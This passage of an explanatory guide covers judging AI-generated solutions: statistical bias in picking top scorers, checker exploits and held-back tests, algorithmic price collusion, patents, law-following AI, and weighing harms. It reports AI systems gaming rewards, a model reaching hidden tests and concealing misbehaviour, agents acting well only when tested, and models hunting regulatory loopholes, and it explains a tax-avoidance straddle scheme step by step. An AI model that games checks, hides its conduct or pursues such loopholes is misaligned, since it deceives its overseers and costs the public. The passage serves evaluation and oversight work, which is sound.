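2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The highest of 100 scores therefore averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5.
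3. Since *q* and *e* have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score. The winner's true quality is therefore about 1.8.

| Candidates | Average top score | Average true quality of the winner | Average quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Choosing by score still helps a lot, because a candidate picked at random would average 0. But the gap between the winner's score and its quality grows with the number of candidates, so a buyer who hears that a design scored 3.5 should ask how many designs the system generated.

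Smith and Winkler's paper also considered three options whose true values differ, but the expected disappointments it reported were too small. A reader, Tim Nieman, noticed the error, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction attributing it to a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22.

### Shrinking the score

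The usual correction, called *shrinkage*, moves each score towards the average of the batch. If the average is *m*, the best estimate of a candidate's true quality is

*m* + *k*(*s* − *m*), where *k* = (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error).

In the example above, *k* is ½. If designs average 60 points and the winner scores 90, we should expect the winner to be worth about 75.

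If every score is equally reliable, shrinkage lowers expectations but doesn't change the ranking. If some scores are more reliable than others, the ranking can change. Suppose design A scores 3.0 on a rough test whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, and design B scores 2.2 on a better test whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. With the same spread of quality as before, *k* is 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B. The estimates are 1.5 for A and about 1.8 for B, so B is the better choice.

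Readers commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it isn't obvious what to assume about true quality before seeing the scores. With a large batch, we can estimate most of this from the scores. If two judges score every candidate independently, the correlation between their scores is an estimate of *k*. In the Stanford study, the correlation between two experts' novelty ratings was about 0.26, so if one expert rates a proposal two points above average, we should expect a large panel to rate it only about half a point above. This works only if the two scores have separate errors, so running the same program twice usually doesn't help, because it gives the same score with the same mistakes.

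### When a few errors are enormous

Shrinkage of this kind assumes that very large errors are very rare, as they are under a bell curve. But a bug in a checker can give a terrible candidate a perfect score. Statisticians call errors *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve.

Suppose that in the earlier example, where quality and error are both standard normal, a bug also adds 10 points to one candidate in 100, at random. In a batch of 100, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one candidate gets the bonus, and that candidate will almost certainly win. If only one gets it, the winner is on average no better than a candidate picked at random. Over many batches, generating 100 candidates instead of ten lowers the winner's average true quality from about 1.0 to about 0.8.

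Halving the scores doesn't fix this, because it would turn a score of 10 into an estimate of 5. The right estimate is about 0, since a score that high almost always comes from the bug. In this example, we should expect a solution that scores 3.5 to be much better than one that scores 10.

Evolutionary systems are probably more prone to exploiting the score than the example suggests. They build new candidates from the highest-scoring old ones, so once a candidate triggers a bug that raises its score, later candidates are likely to trigger it too.

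### Tests that separate ingenuity from exploitation

Evaluators can hold back some tests until the search has finished. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses this method to study thousands of attempts to optimize code, scoring the results on tasks that the agents couldn't access. A held-back test also removes the optimizer's curse, because the luck that helped the winner in the first test doesn't carry over to the new one. In the example with 100 candidates, the winner would score about 1.8 on average in the new test. If evaluators retest ten finalists and again choose the highest scorer, some of the bias returns.

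Held-back tests should cover cases that the search didn't use, such as grids whose size isn't a perfect square. The system must not be able to access them, as GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions showed. The tests must also look like ordinary use. Lehman and colleagues describe how the researcher Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to recognize it and stop copying themselves there. Ofria eventually had to monitor them in the main environment.

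Changing the checker is another good test, because an exploit usually depends on a fault in one checker. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues had a fast checker that used rounded numbers and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. A team can search with the fast checker and confirm the winner with the exact one. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes a similar comparison between benchmarks. The score of one Poolside model rose by 20 per cent over a weekend on a programming benchmark, to about 64 per cent, which would have put it in first place. Its results on other benchmarks hadn't jumped, so the team suspected an exploit and soon found one. However, two checkers can have the same fault, as two pump simulators would if neither included sand.

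Someone should also work out why the candidate scores so well, then test that explanation by changing the suspected cause and checking whether the score changes. If a landing program scores well only because a number overflows, its score will drop sharply when the simulator can store larger numbers. The system's own explanation isn't enough, since METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour. A missing explanation doesn't prove exploitation either, since nobody could fully explain how Thompson's tone-detecting circuit worked, yet it did tell the tones apart.

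Finally, the evaluators can describe the mechanism to whoever set the task and ask whether they accept it, preferably before revealing the score, because a very high score makes people more willing to say yes. Anyone would reject a program that deletes the answer files. Other surprising solutions are acceptable. One team searched for ways a damaged six-legged robot could walk, including without any foot touching the ground. They assumed that this was impossible, but in simulation the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. The team wanted as many different gaits as possible for robots with broken legs, so they had good reason to accept this one.

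### When the task was badly stated

Sometimes the person who set the task rejects a solution that broke no rule and exploited no bug. An evolutionary program designed an optical system that scored twice as well as the best known designs and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Further tests of its optics would not have exposed a fault, because the problem was that the designers had never specified a maximum thickness.

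NIST, the American standards institute, says that scoring must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming. The lens requirements failed to capture the intent. That is the designers' mistake, but the design is still useless to someone building a camera. The sensible response is to reject it, add the missing requirement and run the search again. The evaluators should also rescore the old candidates, since a good one may have ranked below the exploit.

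Fixing a flawed measure once may not stop programs from exploiting it. When a program that evolved jumping creatures measured the height of their centre of gravity, some of the winners were tall towers. The researcher switched to measuring how high the lowest block rose, and the new winners were tall poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air. In another project, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model, got results that broke a different physical law, and gave up on the collaboration. If each fix leads to a new exploit, the measure may be too far from the real goal to be worth patching.

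The guard puzzle is harder to judge because the verdict depends on what the task was for. If the aim was to solve a logic puzzle, the strategy that earned $83 is correct and the guards are at fault. If someone had wanted to know how easily cheap language models abandon their instructions, the $110 strategy would be the useful result. The person who set the task has to say which they meant, and they may not realise they hadn't decided until they see an exploit.

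## Whether the solution is lawful

A solution that works may still be illegal to use. People who ask "is it legal?" often combine three questions: whether anyone may use the solution, who is liable for any harm it causes, and whether anyone can own it. A company may lawfully sell an irrigation pump designed by an AI system, but if a seal bursts and ruins a crop, the company may have to pay the farmer. If no human invented the pump, the company can't validly patent it, and rivals may be free to copy it. Even a patent wouldn't give the company permission to sell the pump, because a patent is only a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. For example, the owner of a patent on a new drug still needs a regulator's approval before selling the drug.

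### Finding the rules that apply

Most legal rules cover an activity or its effects, whether a person or a machine thought of the activity. A reviewer can therefore start by describing what the solution does, to whom and where, without mentioning AI. That description usually points to the relevant law.

| What the solution does | Law to check | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes a product that people buy | Product safety | EU traders may sell only safe consumer products |
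| Treats, prevents or diagnoses disease | Medicines and medical devices | A US company needs approval before selling a new drug |
| Sets prices, or shares information with rivals | Competition | Rivals may not agree on prices |
| Uses information about identifiable people | Data protection | The EU restricts important decisions about people that software makes alone |
| Selects people for jobs, homes or loans | Discrimination | A US employer's neutral-looking test can be unlawful if it excludes one group more often and isn't related to the job |

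One solution can fall under several laws. A program that ranks patients for a heart scan might count as a medical device, process health data and disadvantage one ethnic group. The reviewer should read the official text, because summaries go out of date, and record which country's law she checked and when.

Unconventional solutions are harder to classify because legislators wrote the categories with earlier products in mind. In the United States, many makers of medical devices get permission to sell a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no equivalent exists, US law puts the new device in the highest-risk class by default, even if it is harmless, unless the maker persuades the Food and Drug Administration to reclassify it. A safe but unusual device may therefore take much longer to reach patients than a familiar one.

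If no legal category fits the solution, the reviewer needs to know whether the law allows it by default. People may generally sell a new kind of chair unless it is unsafe, but they may not sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. It helps to ask the regulator which default applies before anyone builds the solution.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Pricing software can fall outside a prohibition and still have the effect the prohibition exists to prevent. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market with two sellers, each controlled by a simple learning program. Each unit cost 1 to make. Sellers competing without regard to the future would each charge about 1.47, and a single owner controlling both would charge about 1.92.

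In each period, both programs chose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. They could see the two prices from the previous period, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. Each program kept a table of 3,375 numbers, one for every price in every situation. Each number, written *Q*, estimated the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updated the number it had just used:

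new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (profit just earned + δ × best *Q* in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives later profits. In the main experiment α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not send each other messages.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 of these markets until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the result as

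Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. The average was 0.85, and it stayed between about 0.7 and 0.9 when they varied the learning settings. With three sellers it fell to 0.64, and with four to 0.56.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival responded with a price war. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 in the next period. In most cases prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In the main test, the program that cut its price ended up worse off more than 95 per cent of the time. Programs that couldn't remember past prices, or that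 gave no weight to future profits, charged nearly competitive prices, as we would expect if the threat of a price war was keeping prices up.

Learning was slow, taking about 850,000 periods with middling settings. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that prices changed about once an hour in a study of German petrol stations. At that rate, a million periods would take 114 years. Profits began to rise well before learning finished, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.2 before recovering, so most of the coordination was specific to the original pair.

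Other research suggests that the problem is less universal and harder to define. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports that experiments find high prices in some configurations, and that access to full feedback can make a program's prices competitive. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simpler programs, which estimate demand with a faulty model and then choose the best price, can settle on high prices without any threats. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

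### How competition law treats these programs

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Under both laws, firms may generally watch each other's public prices and respond to them independently. Two firms that separately trained programs like Calvano's would therefore probably break neither law, even though their customers would pay almost as much as a cartel would charge. Article 102 of the treaty prohibits abuse of a dominant position, but many sellers that use pricing software aren't dominant.

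Competitors who agree to fix prices can break the law even when software sets the prices. In 2015 a seller of posters on Amazon pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with rivals, partly by agreeing on how their pricing software would work. It is harder to judge whether competitors break the law when they share the same software. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords gave the company confidential data, which its software used to recommend rents. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would restrict how RealPage uses such data.

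Two states have passed statutes aimed at shared pricing software. Since January 2026, California has prohibited using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing another business into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends. The term covers tools that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates among them by pooling their data. Neither statute clearly applies to two shops that each train their own program on public prices.

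*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) calls the legal focus on overt communication counterproductive, because learning programs can coordinate through the market itself. If legislators banned the high prices instead, a court would have to decide how a firm may lawfully respond when it learns, as human shopkeepers also do, that price cuts start price wars.

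Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand the programs and test them in a simulated version of the industry, which they can't do with a human manager. This would have exposed the price wars in their own experiment. The test would work less well when the authority doesn't know the sellers' costs, and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes simulations in which an audit missed high prices for that reason. In Calvano's model, for example, a price of 1.78 is far above the competitive level if each unit costs 1, but competition would produce almost the same price if the unit cost and the product's value to buyers were both 0.3 higher.

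A firm can run the price-cut test itself before it uses pricing software. It should also ask the vendor which competitors use the same product and whether the vendor pools their data, since those facts bear most directly on whether a court would find an agreement.

### Within the letter of the law, against its purpose

A solution can also comply with the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, which is specification gaming with a statute in place of a scoring program. In tax law, this often fails because many countries have general *anti-avoidance rules*. Under a 2010 US statute, if a court finds the "economic substance" of a transaction relevant, the transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. The British rule, from 2013, lets the tax authority cancel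 the benefit of arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. EU countries must disregard arrangements that are not genuine and whose main purpose is a corporate tax advantage that defeats the aim of the law.

These rules make purpose part of the law, so a scheme that follows every detailed provision can still fail in court. Other areas of law offer less protection against such schemes. For example, courts are usually reluctant to extend a criminal statute to conduct its wording doesn't cover, because people should be able to know in advance what is a crime.

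Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested language models on 36 known American tax strategies, which they reconstructed step by step. Each reconstruction took an expert at least nine hours. The paper calls a strategy *viable* if it has enough legal basis that a taxpayer who discloses it may avoid penalties, and *correct* if it would survive in court. Taxpayers often use strategies that are viable but incorrect and hope to avoid an audit.

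The researchers then gave two 2024 models the relevant legal texts, the background facts and the goal of each strategy, and asked them to work out the steps. A tax expert gave top marks to 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which passes its gains and losses to its participants, and a straddle, a pair of investments in which one rises by as much as the other falls. Here is how it works, with made-up numbers:

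1. A taxpayer owns 90 per cent of the fund. The fund sells the losing investment at a loss of $100, and $90 of the loss goes to the taxpayer.
2. Other participants put in money, which reduces the taxpayer's share to 10 per cent.
3. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning investment at a gain of $100. Only $10 of the gain goes to the taxpayer.

The fund has made nothing overall, but the taxpayer reports a net loss of $80. The scheme avoids Congress's restrictions on straddles because the fund sells both investments in the same tax year.

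In a later article quoted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), the same researchers called the strategy "probably a loser in court". The expert who gave it the top mark had judged whether it worked under the excerpts of legal texts supplied. A court would apply the rest of the law too, and a loss of $80 on investments that lost nothing is the kind of mismatch that anti-avoidance rules target. If someone asks an AI system for a lawful plan but supplies only some of the rules, the plan will probably satisfy only those.

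The claim of novelty is also uncertain. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and official documents and found nothing like the scheme. Tax advisers guard their plans closely, so this one probably wasn't in the model's training data, but an adviser may also have sold it for years without leaving a public trace.

A larger experiment suggests that AI systems will find loopholes wherever people train them to score well under a set of rules. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 of these on real regulations, removing the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a model to get high scores under the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. After each round, they added a rule against any loophole the model had used.

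The trained model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. Without that training, the model found 54 per cent in the same number of answers, so it had much of the ability from the start. It may have read about some of these loopholes, since they were publicly documented. The simulation also had no court that could reject a strategy for defeating a rule's purpose, which probably made loopholes more profitable than they would be in practice. Still, new rules redirected the search to subtler loopholes rather than ending it, as happened with the jumping creatures whose designer kept changing the measure.

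Governments could run the same search. The abstract of *Shelter Check*, an earlier article by Blair-Stanek's group, suggests that Congress or the Treasury could close tax loopholes before anyone uses them. It warns of "a huge, silent hit to the treasury" if large law or accounting firms get the technology first. The article also discusses requiring taxpayers to report strategies that AI found, though it would be hard to prove that a particular adviser's idea came from AI.

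### Who answers for harm

An AI system isn't a legal person, so anyone it harms has to claim against a person or an organisation. The chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument.

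Those who may have to pay for harm include the system's developer, the maker of a product based on its design, and whoever chose to use it. In the EU, a new directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Under it, someone injured by a defective product has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. In the United States, the rules vary by state, and many claims require proof of carelessness.

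Courts often judge carelessness partly by comparing what someone did with normal practice in the field. An engineer who builds a bridge to an AI's unfamiliar design can't point to thousands like it, as she could with a standard bridge. Her best defence may be her records of independent tests, the design's known weaknesses and her reasons for going ahead.

Some offences also require intent. *Who Leads and Who Collects* says researchers are still asking how to assign liability for collusion that no human intended.

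### Building AI agents to follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that in high-stakes settings, developers should have to design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when the people they serve order them. It focuses mainly on future agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer, and its greatest concern is their use by governments. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, but "AI henchmen", the paper's term for agents with no such limits, might carry out any of them. Liability after the fact is a weak safeguard here because immunity often protects officials and the state. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it official power.

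O'Keefe and colleagues propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current systems can read and reason about ordinary statutes "with some reliability", and that future agents could consult lawyers in hard cases. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes the proposal as making an agent a legal actor without giving it the full rights of a legal person, and examines its legal basis and technical feasibility.

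A commenter on O'Keefe's earlier post, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, objected that requiring AI to follow the law adds little, because an AI that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously a good idea to obey. O'Keefe replied that he meant a defined set of laws, not every law. That narrows the proposal sensibly, but somebody then has to choose the set. The 2025 article also argues that aligning AI with law is more legitimate than aligning it with values. This answers the commenter well when people's preferences conflict, since a legislature has at least settled the matter in public, but it is a much weaker answer where the government writes unjust laws.

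It may also be hard to tell whether an agent follows the law, because it might behave well only during tests, as Ofria's digital organisms did. The agent must be good at judging legality, too. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered each of their 36 tax strategies so that it clearly failed, the three strongest models they tested, from 2025, still called between 12 and 20 of them viable. Newer models may do better, but an agent that errs towards "yes" would be bad at catching its own user's unlawful schemes.

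Even perfect obedience to the law would leave the gaps described above. A law-following pricing program could still learn to keep prices high where no law forbids it, and a law-following tax adviser could still look for loopholes. The proposal is most convincing for clear prohibitions, such as those on extortion or breaking into computers, where the agent has little to interpret. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, but *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) does not claim that they reached a consensus.

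### Who can own it

To get a patent, an applicant has to show that an invention meets three tests:

- *Novelty.* No single earlier disclosure contains every element of the claimed invention. An obscure thesis counts if the public could read it.
- *Inventive step*, which US law calls non-obviousness. A skilled person who knew all the earlier work would not have found the invention obvious.
- *Usefulness*, or in Europe industrial application. The invention has a practical use.

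Suppose a pump combines a curved blade, a ceramic seal and a solar controller. If one earlier pump had the blade and seal and another had the controller, the new pump passes the novelty test. It may still fail the inventive step test if any competent engineer would have combined the three parts. The usefulness test matters for systems that generate candidates in bulk. Many of the crystals GNoME predicted have no known use, and a chemist can't patent a compound in the United States without saying what it is good for. An application must also explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it.

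A team that posts a design its AI produced online before applying for a patent may lose the chance to patent it in Europe, where the inventor's own publication usually counts against a later application from the day it appears. US law gives the inventor a year after publication to file.

Patent offices also generally require a human inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents in several countries on inventions he said his AI system, DABUS, had made by itself. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only natural persons can be inventors. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in 2023. South Africa granted a patent that named DABUS, but its patent office doesn't check whether an invention meets the legal tests for a patent.

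The US Patent and Trademark Office's current guidance, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (28 November 2025), treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. Examiners must reject an application that lists an AI system as an inventor. A person can be the inventor if they conceived the invention, which means having "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or research plan isn't enough. The person must know the invention in enough detail that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research.

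The USPTO's November 2025 guidance replaced its February 2024 version, which applied the test for joint inventors to a person working with an AI system. The USPTO now uses that test only among humans, because an AI system can't be a joint inventor. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call this a significant policy shift. Rich and Borella (2025) call it a change of emphasis, since both versions rely on the same court decisions and examiners are now supposed to be more willing to grant patents. Rich and Borella are right about the law, because an office's guidance can't overrule the courts. An applicant may get a patent more easily but still lose it if a rival challenges it.

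The guidance is unclear about one common situation. If a person asks an AI system for a better pump and it returns a complete design, the person will have a definite idea of the invention after reading it. It is doubtful that this counts as *conceiving* the invention, because the idea was complete before it reached anyone's mind. Molecule.one announced that its AI systems "conceived and validated" their new reaction, and a rival challenging a US patent on the reaction could quote that statement. The company's better argument would be that its chemists found the incompatible ingredients and helped arrive at a process that worked. People who want a patent should keep dated notes of what they asked, what the system answered and what they changed.

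Copyright follows a similar principle in the United States. In March 2025 an appeals court rejected another of Thaler's claims, holding that a work needs a human author. A person can hold copyright in the parts of a text or drawing that they created or creatively arranged. Copyright protects only how someone expresses an idea, so copyright in a pump's manual doesn't stop anyone from building the pump.

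Even if the user of an AI system can't patent its solution, someone else may already have done so. Anyone who uses a patented invention without permission infringes the patent, even if they or their AI system arrived at it independently. Before using a design, a company should search for patents in force wherever it plans to make or sell it.

### When lawful and good come apart

A lawful solution can do harm. US executives may not trade on secret information about their companies, but a rule from 2000 allowed them to sell shares through a plan they had set up before learning it. Until 2023 the rule set no waiting period, so an executive could start selling almost immediately after adopting a plan. An AI system told to maximise an executive's gains within the rules could have recommended this, and a reviewer who checked only whether it was legal might have approved it, even though other investors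 stood to lose. Liu and colleagues used this rule as one source for their simulations.

An unlawful plan can also do good. In the 1990s, giving clean needles to people who inject drugs was a crime in many American states, even as evidence grew that needle exchanges reduced the spread of HIV. If an AI system had proposed an exchange to a city in one of those states, a reviewer would have had to report that the proposal was illegal. The city could then have asked the state to change its law, and many states have since changed theirs.

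## Whether the solution is good for people

A needle exchange is good for the people who use it if fewer of them catch HIV. Some neighbours may still object to having one on their street, and some voters may think it wrong for a city to help anyone inject drugs. A reviewer who calls a needle exchange good has to say which people she is counting and what she means by good.

### Whose good, and by what standard

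Suppose an AI system proposes new places to station a region's ambulances. The plan cuts the average response time from nine minutes to eight, but one remote valley loses its station, and its residents wait 25 minutes instead of 14. The planners expect the change to save 12 lives a year among the 480,000 people in the towns and to lead to two more deaths a year among the 20,000 in the valley.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind distinguishes several things an AI system might serve. He was writing about designing such systems, but his distinctions also help in judging a single output.

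| Standard | What it asks about the ambulance plan |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Did average response time fall, as the planners literally asked? |
| Intentions | Is this what the planners meant by a faster service? |
| Preferences | Do residents choose it, or would they if they knew the figures? |
| Interests | Do more people survive and recover, whatever they say they want? |
| Values | Is it right to treat the valley this way? |

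The plan follows the instructions, but it may not match the intentions if the planners assumed nobody would end up much worse off. Preferences are a better guide to what residents want, but people sometimes want things that harm them, such as cigarettes. Judging the plan by residents' interests avoids that problem, but then somebody has to decide what is good for other people, who may disagree. Values include things that no single resident's interests cover, such as fairness between the towns and the valley.

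Because people's values differ, Gabriel argues that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to identify the one true morality. One test he discusses comes from John Rawls, who asked what people would choose if they didn't know their position in society. Someone who didn't know where she lived might accept the ambulance plan because it lowers her overall chance of dying. She might also refuse it because, although it saves 2.5 people per 100,000 in the towns, 10 more people per 100,000 die in the valley. The test doesn't settle the matter, but it shows that people would be disagreeing about whether small gains for many can justify a larger loss for a few.

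A harmful solution can satisfy the instructions, intentions and preferences of whoever ordered it. Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed this in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). Their company's software designs possible medicines and normally avoids molecules that it predicts will be toxic. For a conference on misuse, they set it to favor toxic molecules instead. Within hours it listed thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. The team made none of them, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction. The software was working as well as it does when it designs medicines, and a reviewer who checked only novelty and feasibility might have approved the list.

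The people most at risk from those molecules had no part in ordering them. So before asking who has standing to decide, a reviewer should list everyone a solution might affect, including people who will never use it and people not yet born.

### Four ways to weigh the effects

*Cost-benefit analysis* converts effects into money and adds them up. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million and the ambulance plan costs an extra £5 million a year, the net benefit is 10 × £2 million − £5 million, or £15 million a year. The best argument for this method is that it counts people who might otherwise be overlooked. The valley's residents know which station closed and can protest, but the 12 people saved each year will probably never know that the plan saved them.

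The usual objection is that a total doesn't show who gains and who loses. Economists often call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, and the plan might pass that test even if nobody compensates the valley. Cost-benefit analysis can also favour the rich, because analysts often measure a benefit by what people would pay for it.

Planners who don't want to put a price on a life can score the plan separately on average wait, longest wait, cost and so on. This is called *multi-criteria analysis*, and it keeps the valley's 25 minutes visible rather than hiding it in a total. If one plan is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on at least one, nobody needs to decide how much each criterion matters. Otherwise somebody has to set weights, and critics object that planners can get almost any answer they want through their choice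 of criteria and weights. For instance, scoring a plan on both "faster ambulances" and "more survivors" counts much of the same benefit twice.

Both methods let a large enough gain outweigh almost any loss. By that reasoning, a hospital could kill one healthy visitor and use her organs to save five patients. Nearly everyone rejects this, which is the best argument for *rights* that nobody may trade away. A right excludes an option before anyone compares gains and losses. If people in the valley have a right to an ambulance within 20 minutes, the plan fails, and the planners should run the search again with that limit as a requirement.

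The standard objection to rights is that they conflict and that respecting one can cause serious harm. Keeping the valley's station as it is means that 12 people who might have lived die in the towns each year, and they had a claim to emergency care too. Someone who relies on a right should say where it comes from and whether it would still hold if 1,200 people died each year.

*Precaution* applies when a mistake might be impossible to undo. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The case for precaution is strongest for unfamiliar technologies, because estimates of how likely the damage is are largely guesses, and people learn from an irreversible mistake too late to correct it. The best-known objection, from the legal scholar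 Cass Sunstein, is that avoiding one risk often creates another, so a strict version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, if the forecast for the ambulance plan is right, ten people the plan would have saved will die during each year of further study.

Precaution is therefore most useful when one option is much easier to reverse than another. The region could try the plan for six months while keeping the valley's building and crew, which would be much safer than selling the building on the first day.

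### An AI-designed rule that won votes

Designers can let people vote instead of choosing a standard for them. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design a rule for sharing money, using votes to measure its success.

Their game has four players. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same smaller amount, except in the equal version, where all four receive 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent, and a rule determines how the fund is shared. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything. But if the rule splits the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin contributed, so each player earns more by contributing nothing and still taking a share of what the others put in.

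The team compared the AI's rule with three rules based on familiar political ideas. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and puts in 5, and the poor players have 2 each and put in both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it like this:

| Rule | How it shares the fund | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
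| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

None of these rules is obviously best. Under equal sharing, people contributed less and less over time. The libertarian rule rewards contributions but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in this example ends the round with 7.5 coins but would have had at least 10 by contributing nothing, and in the experiments rich players contributed less when the others were poorer.

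Koster and colleagues designed the AI's rule in four steps:

1. They recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate them. These simulated players also voted, with a probability that depended on how much each rule had paid them relative to their starting coins.
2. They trained a second network to choose payouts that would win the simulated players' votes.
3. They tested the resulting rule on new human players against a rival rule.
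4. They used the new data to improve the simulated players, and trained the rule again.

In the tests, people recruited online in the UK and the US played ten practice rounds with equal sharing, then ten rounds under each of two rules, in varying order. They then voted for the rule they wanted to play again. If three of the four players in a group voted for a rule, the group had a 75 per cent chance of playing the last four rounds under it, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

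| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |
| A rule trained on selfish simulated players | 421 of 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 62.4% of 244 players | 62% |

The first three rows add up to 3,260 votes, but the paper reports 2,508 participants for that experiment, so the exact sample size is unclear. The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They tended to give the poor players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

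The AI's rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. Koster and colleagues could describe the rule in such simple terms because they designed the system without memory, so its payouts depended only on the current round.

The most informative comparison is with the liberal egalitarian rule, because it had beaten the other conventional rules tested in simulated contests. Against it, the AI's rule won only 55 per cent of the vote overall and 47 per cent in the most unequal groups, where there was no reliable difference between the two rules. The result supports the claim that a machine can find a sharing rule that many people like at least as much as the standard ones, but it doesn't show that the AI found a clearly better way to treat the poor.

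### What winning a vote does not show

A majority can prefer a rule that treats a minority badly, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge. In their game, three of the four players were usually poor, so a rule could win 75 per cent of the vote while giving the rich player nothing. The rule trained on selfish simulated players paid mostly the poor players, but it lost the vote because the rich players soon stopped contributing and everyone earned less.

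The rich players were therefore safe from the majority only because they could withhold their coins, and the people in the valley have nothing to withhold. If the whole region voted on the ambulance plan, the towns could outvote the valley 24 to 1 without losing anything, and only a right or a sense of fairness would protect the valley.

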